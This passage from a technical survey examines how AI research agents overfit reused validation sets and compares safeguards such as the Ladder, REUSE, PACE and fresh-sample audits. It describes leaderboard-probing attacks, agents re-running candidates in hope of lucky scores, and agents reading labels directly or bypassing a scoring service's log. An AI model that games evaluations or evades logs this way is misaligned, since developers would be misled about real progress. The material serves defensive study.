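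2. Otherwise, the server displays the old best again.

An error between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. A record of which submissions set a new best, and at what value, therefore takes only about log(k/η)/η bits for k submissions. Putting this into the earlier bound for b bits of feedback gives a total error of order

η + √(log(k/η)/(ηn)).

A larger step size η makes the displayed score coarser but reveals less about the test set. The two error terms balance when η is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the total error is of the same order.

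For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is (16.1/10,000)^(1/3), or about 0.12. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the best step is between five and six points and the margin is about 16 points, which is far too wide to certify a one-point gain. Certifying that gain would take about 24 million items even without the constants. If the candidates were fixed in advance, about 53,000 items would be enough.

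*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) slightly improved the rate with a randomized version, whose error is of order 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. On 10,000 items, this lowers the factor from 0.046 to 0.025. Any further improvement would also improve the best known bounds for adaptive queries in general.

#### Tests with a smaller step

Blum and Hardt also proposed a version without a fixed step for practical use. It displays a new score only if the submission beats the best previous one by more than one standard error of the paired difference, which can be a few tenths of a point. They call this test a heuristic because it does not correct for adaptive choices or the number of comparisons.

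They first tested this version against the majority vote, letting the attacker combine only the labelings that had set a new best score. The inflation was no larger than expected from picking the best random labeling, because random labelings set few new bests and so left the attacker little to combine.

They then replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 public test items and 8,400 private ones. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. None of these differences was statistically significant. But this contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the test shows only that the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings. The teams had also chosen their submissions based on Kaggle's full scores, and might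 have made different choices with less feedback.

#### Small test sets, many accounts and several criteria

In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found that the Ladder can fail badly on small test sets. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 attributes unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the patients for the leaderboard. The attacker submitted a model for each attribute and noted which one had last improved the displayed score. In each later round, the attacker combined the attributes selected so far with each of the others. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the displayed error was about 0.4, when the true error should have been close to 1.

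A research agent that always builds on its last accepted change follows much the same procedure. The attack needed about 250 submissions per leaderboard item, so we can infer little from it about large validation sets, but some agents search on only a few dozen items. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found less overfitting when the Ladder required stronger evidence of improvement. They also proposed showing an average over random resamples of the test items instead of the actual score, which makes it harder to identify the useful attributes.

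The guarantee also weakens when one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that each have their own Ladder and share their results are in the same position as one participant with ten accounts. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, which works however many accounts a participant has.

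Allouah and Duchi extended the Ladder to benchmarks with several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder records a submission only if it clearly improves on the best score under some weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the recorded scores. They tested a simpler rule, which required an improvement of more than half a point, in attacks on one language-model benchmark. The attacker still finished first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 66.8% of trials when it received feedback on separate tasks, compared with 8.4% when it received a single average. Requiring a larger improvement reduced these false wins but could also hide real progress.

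### Rounding, noise and one-bit answers

The majority vote of 400 random labelings of 10,000 two-class items gives a rough comparison of kinds of feedback. The true accuracy is always 50%.

| Answer to each query | What it hides | Score of the majority vote | Cost to an honest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Nothing | 56.3% | None |
| Score rounded to a whole point | Most differences under a point | 56.8% | Small gains often look like ties |
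| Score with normally distributed noise of one point | The effect of any one item | 52.8% | Two candidates half a point apart appear in the wrong order 36% of the time |
| Whether the candidate beat the best so far | The size of every gain and loss | About 52% | No sign of how close a rejected candidate came |

Rounding scores to whole percentage points does not prevent this attack. About 127 of the 400 labelings have rounded scores other than 50%, and a vote among those alone does slightly better than a vote among all 400. Rounding to the nearest five points would prevent the attack, but it would also hide nearly every improvement an agent makes. Even then, an agent can learn the effect of a single item by using a candidate whose score is close to a rounding boundary.

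Added noise works better, but an agent can average it away. Averaging the scores from 100 submissions of the same model reduces the noise by a factor of ten. The server can prevent this by returning the same answer to every identical submission, but an agent could still average the scores of models that differ on only a few items. Differential privacy accounts for this strategy too, because every query counts toward the total privacy loss ε.

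One-bit answers protect about as well as one point of noise in this example, and they always rank candidates correctly on the held-out set. Bertran and colleagues saw no drop in search performance over up to 50 queries, even though one-bit answers don't let an agent tell a near miss from a large loss. Later in a search, when most candidates fail to beat the best so far, nearly every answer is "no" and the agent learns very little from each experiment.

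### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, examined why the guarantees are so much weaker than the results in practice. They found that the worst-case bounds beat simple data splitting only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large, and called this a major obstacle to adoption. One reason was loose constants in the proofs. They tightened the bound for Gaussian noise to within a factor of 2.5 of the error from an actual attack on 5,000 items, so better proofs can't improve that bound much, at least in this setting. The bound is still weak because it has to hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit.

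Their solution, Guess and Check, gives narrower intervals to analysts who don't overfit:

1. Split the held-out data into a guess set and a check set.
2. For each query, use any method on the guess set to propose a score and a margin of error.
3. Compare the proposed score with the score on the check set, allowing for the uncertainty of the check set itself.
4. If the proposed interval passes, release it. The analyst learns only that it passed.
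5. If it fails, release a rounded score from the check set with the same margin, and require wider margins for later guesses.

The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of passes and failures, so the minimum margin grows with each failure. For a search as long as Karpathy's and a check set of 10,000 items, the paper's formula gives a minimum margin of about 3.0 points at the 700th query if no guess has failed. If five have failed and answers are rounded to one point, the minimum is about 6.0 points. For 700 candidates fixed in advance, it would be 2.3 points.

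Rogers and colleagues tested the method with up to 40,000 queries, most chosen in advance and a few designed to overfit. The method could answer roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound allowed, and it beat data splitting when there were at least 2,000 data points. With at least 8,000 data points, using Thresholdout for the guesses increased the number of queries nearly a hundredfold again. In a run with 30,000 data points, only four guesses failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within twice the actual error.

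The margins were still wide for this purpose. In that last run, the guess started at six points and grew with each failure, up to a limit of 17. The researchers also tuned each method to their own sequence of queries, in which only those at perfect-square positions were hard. An agent that bases every candidate on previous scores might cause more failures.

### Why these methods are rare in practice

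Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that it would be interesting to use the Ladder in a real competition. Published tests since then have mostly used simulations, archived scores or data from past competitions. Organizers have usually preferred to limit submissions and use a private test set for the final ranking, which seems to have worked well on Kaggle. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that coarse scores and submission limits make it harder for participants to improve their models.

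Some recent agent systems restrict feedback, though usually without noise or a formal privacy guarantee. The evaluation framework of Sun and colleagues returns only the decision to accept or reject a change. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) extracts only the overall pass rate on held-out cases. On its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to just two more cases passed, yet the developers consider this result their only good evidence of generalization. Their other held-out sets have four to eight cases, too few for any feedback to be informative.

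Other developers avoid reusing held-out data altogether. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites the work on reusable held-out sets but requires a fresh sample for each candidate, collected only after the candidate is fixed. This is simpler and gives a tighter guarantee for each decision, as long as fresh data are easy to collect.

Keeping the labels secret is another practical obstacle. All these methods need a server that the agent can't bypass. But many agents run on a machine that also stores the validation data, where they could read the labels directly instead of inferring them from the scores.

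*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes an agent that improves recommendation models at the Chinese company NetEase. Zhang, Chen and Xiao note that reusable held-out sets and the Ladder can make false improvements less likely, but don't determine when a system should commit a change, test it again or undo it. A mistaken score on a leaderboard affects only the ranking, whereas a change accepted in their system becomes part of the code on which the agent runs all its later experiments.

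## Rules for accepting improvements and rationing queries

Coarser feedback reveals less about the held-out items, but an agent still needs a rule for how much evidence justifies keeping a change. Without one, it risks false promotions, where it accepts changes that score better on the held-out set but are no better on the population.

### How REUSE tests a change

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) so that a search can use the same evaluation set in every round:

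1. The search proposes K candidates. It may use any development data and the outcomes of earlier rounds.
2. A separate evaluator counts the items that only the candidate gets right (wins) and the items that only the incumbent gets right (losses).
3. A sign test gives the probability of at least that many wins if every disagreement were a fair coin toss.
4. If this probability is small enough for at least one candidate, the evaluator promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain.
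5. The search learns only which candidate the evaluator promoted, if any.

With 60 wins and 40 losses, the probability is 2.8%, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept the candidate. REUSE needs a stricter level because the search has adapted to earlier decisions. If there were p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, they could have happened in C(t − 1, p)·K^p ways. The search sees nothing else from the evaluation set, so each of these histories determines the incumbent and the next K candidates without reference to the items. The sign test is valid for each of these comparisons, and a union bound covers them all. Each comparison gets the level

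δ = α/(t(t + 1)·(p + 1)(p + 2)·C(t − 1, p)·K^(p+1)),

where α is the tolerated probability of even one false promotion in the whole run. Half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

At round 50, after three promotions and with eight candidates per round, there are 18,424 × 8³, or about 9.4 million, possible histories. With α = 0.05, δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on a share d of the items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

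√(2d·ln(2/δ)/n).

For d = 5%, the required gain is 1.8 points with 10,000 items and 4.0 points with 2,000. On the smaller set, the two systems would disagree on about 100 items, and the candidate would have to win about 90 of them. An ordinary 5% test requires a gain of only 0.4 points on the larger set and 0.8 on the smaller. The significance level δ is almost four trillion times stricter than 5%, but the required gain is only about five times larger because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

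Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules that compare a standardized gain with a threshold, the threshold must rise with the number of promotions. Their proof uses an attacker who sees only the decisions. Each of the attacker's candidates combines a tiny real improvement with a random change that doesn't affect performance on the population. When a candidate is promoted, the attacker learns that its random change happens to help on the evaluation items. The attacker then combines all the lucky changes into a candidate with no real gain, much as the majority vote combines random labelings.

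The guarantee also requires the evaluation set to be independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. A benchmark that the language model saw in pretraining doesn't meet this condition, even if the evaluator returns only decisions.

### What the guarantee cost in practice

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other acceptance rules in the 200-round loop described earlier, where the plain rule keeps the best of up to eight changes if it beats the incumbent. The task was to predict forest type from terrain measurements in the Covertype dataset, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed the changes. The researchers ran each rule with 30 random seeds and measured true gains on 50,000 untouched examples.

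| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain (points) | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final true gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Paired test at 0.05 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Paired test at 0.05/1,600 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

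REUSE prevented every false promotion and ended with almost the same true gain as the plain rule, so its guarantee does not appear to have limited improvement here. The plain rule made 75 false promotions, 19% of all the changes it accepted. The worst of them lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, but genuine improvements more than made up for the losses. The choice of rule therefore mattered little for the final model in this experiment, but the plain rule would have misled anyone who wanted to know which of the accepted changes work.

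REUSE matched the plain rule's average partly because of a few unusually good runs. With 2,000 items, four REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5 points, and the median over all 30 was 6.9, compared with 7.2 for the plain rule. The average difference between the two rules on the same seeds was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so REUSE could still reduce the average gain by a few tenths of a point.

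REUSE also benefited from a large development set. The search built up its changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted only promising drafts, rather than a candidate every round. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it queried the 2,000-item evaluation set about four times per run, which kept the number of possible histories small. With one candidate submitted at a time, the detectable gain on a fourth query after two promotions would be about 2.3 points, close to the average gain per promotion. When the researchers instead tested a candidate every round, REUSE made only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 evaluation items and 3.3 with 10,000.

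The evaluation set still helped when the researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and let weaker drafts through. In ten runs, the search made six false promotions without a test on the evaluation set and none with it. The test rejected all nine submissions that were no better than the incumbent.

The experiment provides little evidence that counting histories was necessary. The paired test at 0.05/1,600 doesn't account for adaptation, and it made no false promotions either. Even the ordinary 5% test made only four. The proposer under the plain rule saw the evaluation scores of its past candidates, so limited feedback can't explain why it overfitted so little. The task probably limited the damage, because a small model choosing among a few classifier settings can't exploit evaluation items in the ways that an agent writing arbitrary code might. Nobody has yet published a comparison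 of REUSE with simpler rules on such an agent.

REUSE also produces a certificate, a lower bound on the total gain over the starting system. The tighter of the certificate's two versions averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 with 10,000, when the true gains were about seven points. A developer could report this bound without using any more data.

### PACE and a fixed risk per candidate

False promotions do more damage when there are no real gains to offset them. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this with small language models that solved school mathematics problems while another model edited their instructions. The edits offered no large improvement, and random sampling made the scores noisy. A rule that kept every apparent gain on 40 reused problems accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these edits showed no improvement. The smallest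 model lost 4.9 points.

PACE replaces this rule with a betting test. It starts each comparison with one unit of imaginary money and goes through the items on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. The money grows by half when the candidate is right and shrinks by half when the incumbent is right. The agent accepts the candidate if the money ever reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed run. If the candidate is no better, the expected amount never rises above one unit, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The agent can therefore check after every item and stop early without raising the error rate.

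In the noisy experiment, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction whose removal would greatly improve accuracy. PACE accepted only that removal and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule that keeps every gain. These experiments used only three to five seeds. A paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence of improvement rather than from PACE's particular test.

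The betting test can miss small gains even with unlimited data. If each bet is half the money, the total tends to grow only when the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% when the two systems differ on 5% of items is one percentage point better, yet the total would reach 20 units in fewer than half of tests. Smaller bets would fix this but take longer to confirm large gains.

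PACE limits the risk of a false promotion for each candidate separately, so 1,000 useless candidates could still produce up to 50 false promotions on average. The proof also assumes that each candidate was fixed before the agent saw the items, so it doesn't cover candidates adapted to a reused set. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of that reuse as an empirical question.

### One error budget with new data for every test

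*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the error over an entire run. Its Statistical Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but accepts strong evidence instead of a proof. The search chooses a candidate on development data, freezes it and then tests it on newly drawn confirmation data. The kth confirmation test gets an error level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so the levels add up to no more than 0.05 however long the run lasts.

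In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small benchmark where they knew the true value of every configuration. Accepting candidates on a preliminary screen alone led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The full method made none in 2,000 runs and raised the final result from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. In four other simulations, a separate 5% test for each candidate led to false promotions in 3% to 4% of runs, and the method reduced this to about 0.2%. However, the method ended with worse performance in all four because it rejected more useful changes. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented involved changes with no effect, which would have done no harm.

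The revision also reports a smaller gain on CIFAR-100, an average of 1.5 points for matched pairs of runs. Wu and colleagues attribute the first version's certified improvement of 5.5 points to a different baseline comparison, and they no longer count several of the early results as certified improvements.

They then ran a short search on 100 classes of ImageNet. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so the search kept it. The second gained 0.4 points on development but lost 0.02 on confirmation, so the search rejected it. On 12,804 further images, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than the model it would have replaced.

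For each test, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 images at random from the same pool of about 50,000. Because each draw is new, the test remains a valid measure of accuracy on that pool, even if earlier decisions have influenced the candidate. But new draws would not reveal whether a long search had adapted to the pool itself.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes audits that remove this weakness by collecting new items from the original source for every frozen candidate. The audits also use a second sample to compare the everyday scorer with a trusted one, such as a panel of human judges, and subtract any bias toward particular candidates. In a simulation with a scorer that overstated gains by 25 points, audits without this correction accepted a harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while audits with it never did. However, when the second sample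 didn't represent the scorer's real bias, the corrected audits accepted a harmful change in every run.

The method requires many observations. To confirm a gain ten points above the required minimum, the paper's formula calls for about 85,000 observations at the first audit and 232,000 at the hundredth, for each of three metrics. Checking the scorer accounts for 80% of them. If the scorer is exact, the formula requires only about 4,200 observations at the first audit, but confirming a gain one point above the minimum would take a hundred times as many. The paper does not test the method with a real agent.

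| Rule | Data for each test | What the 5% error limit covers | Protection when candidates adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | The same set | One candidate | No guarantee |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | New draws from a fixed pool | The whole run | Covers accuracy on the pool |
| Fresh-sample audits | New items from the source | The whole run and every metric | Covers population performance, if the search froze the candidate first |
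| REUSE | The same set | The whole run | Covers population performance, if the search sees only decisions |

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes another gate with a fixed error budget. On a set of 52 software problems, the full system solved four more than a control version when using one strong language model and five more when using another. This difference measures the benefit of the system's added search methods, not how often the gate makes mistakes.

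An average gain can also hide losses on tasks that the system used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that accepts a change only if the gain on previously failed tasks exceeds the largest loss allowed on the other tasks plus evaluation error. No change can meet this condition when the score is already close to the maximum. For an agent that fails 5% of its tasks, with an allowed change of two points and three points of combined error, the rule can't confirm any improvement once the expected score reaches about 95.1%. A second rule in the paper measures each candidate's actual losses and can confirm improvements beyond that point. Both rules require more evaluation as the remaining gains shrink.

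### Rationing queries and replacing items

For a developer who doesn't need a formal guarantee, the simplest precaution is a query budget, fixed before the run and enforced by a server that the agent can't bypass. The budget should limit the detail of the answers as well as their number. With 10,000 test items, 50 exact scores leave a worst-case margin of error of 15 points, while 50 yes-or-no answers leave a margin of 4.4 points.

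A query budget may end the search while it is still improving. Karpathy's agent would use up 50 queries in about four hours. No practical limit would stop an agent from using its queries on re-runs in the hope of a lucky score, as agents did in the weak-to-strong study. A budget also shifts most of the search onto development data, which the agent can then overfit. A development score that keeps rising while most submissions fail on the guarded set is a sign of this overfitting.

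Next, the developer can use separate sets for the search and the final choice, as AIRA2 does. Splitting 10,000 items in half raises the standard error of a 90% score from 0.30 to 0.42 points. The winner's score on the selection set is still too high, by about 0.8 points if it is the best of 20 equally good finalists. The search may also have spent time on changes that help only on the search set. To check, the developer can score each accepted version, in order, on the selection set after the search ends. If scores level off there but keep rising on the search set, the later changes probably fitted the search set. Running this check during the search would turn the selection set into another validation set.

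Drawing fresh items each round prevents adaptation to a fixed sample, but it uses a lot of data. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on 5% of items, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs about 3,100 items to detect a true one-point gain 80% of the time, so 700 rounds would use about 2.2 million. This is practical when a program can generate and score new problems, but rarely when people have to label them.

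Even with fresh items, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would accept about 35 of 700 useless changes. New batches may also differ from old ones if the source changes over time. Scoring the original baseline on every batch helps detect both problems. If the baseline's score changes by more than noise would explain, the data have probably changed. If the incumbent's lead over the baseline stops growing while the agent keeps recording gains in its log, many of those gains are false.

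### Checking the finalists

A sealed final set gives a clean estimate if nobody has used its items before, including for training or search, and the developer opens it only once, after all changes are finished. If the developer uses the result to revise a candidate, the revised candidate needs new items. Wu and colleagues fixed all seven models from their ImageNet search before opening their final set of 12,804 images, and did not let the results change which model they kept. For seven fixed models and that many images, the union bound gives a margin of 1.5 points. If the developer instead reports the best of several finalists, the reported score again tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, which a method such as SIREN can correct for.

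A sealed set reveals overfitting only after the search has used up its computing budget. Any fault in the scorer, or mismatch between the benchmark and the intended use, affects the sealed set too. Either problem shows up as a good final score followed by poor results under a different scorer or on a different dataset. If someone opens the set a second time without recording it, the reported score looks the same, so only an access log kept by someone outside the project is likely to reveal it.

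Re-scoring the finalists with new random seeds removes the luck of a particular training run. Training five finalists and the incumbent eight times each takes 48 runs, which is four hours in Karpathy's five-minute loop but may require too much compute for a large model. The incumbent needs the same number of new runs under the same conditions. Otherwise, a change of baseline can look like an improvement, as it did in the first version of the CIFAR-100 result. The developer should report the average of the new runs, because picking the best one would bring the bias back.

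Rerunning a finalist with new seeds doesn't correct for chance in which items the test set contains. If the finalist has adapted to those items, its scores may agree closely across seeds and still be too high, and they will all drop by about the same amount on fresh items. If only the original run was lucky, the average score will fall when the developer tries new seeds on the old items.

### One log for all the agents

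Every error budget depends on an accurate count of the tests. Suppose ten agents work on the same problem, each with a 5% budget. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false promotion could be as high as 40%. Giving each agent a budget of 0.5% brings that chance back to 5%, but each agent then needs stronger evidence. If the agents also share results from a reused test set, dividing the budget isn't enough, and a rule like REUSE has to treat their decisions as a single history.

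The fresh-sample proposal numbers all audits in a single sequence, which nobody can reset after a rejection or a change of strategy. Its log records the candidate, the items, the scorer version and whether any result reached the system that proposes changes. Wu and colleagues likewise reserve part of the error budget before each confirmation test and count it as used even if the candidate fails. They warn that restarting the budget without a separate justification would invalidate the guarantee for the whole run.

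A shared log requires a central scoring service, and agents may have to wait for one another. It also can't record information that travels outside the service. For example, an agent might score candidates on its own copy of the labels, or start from code that an earlier project tuned on the same items. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the record of jobs on their machines. Warning signs include evaluation jobs with no matching log entry, and a candidate that scores far above the incumbent on its first logged query but loses most of that lead on new items.
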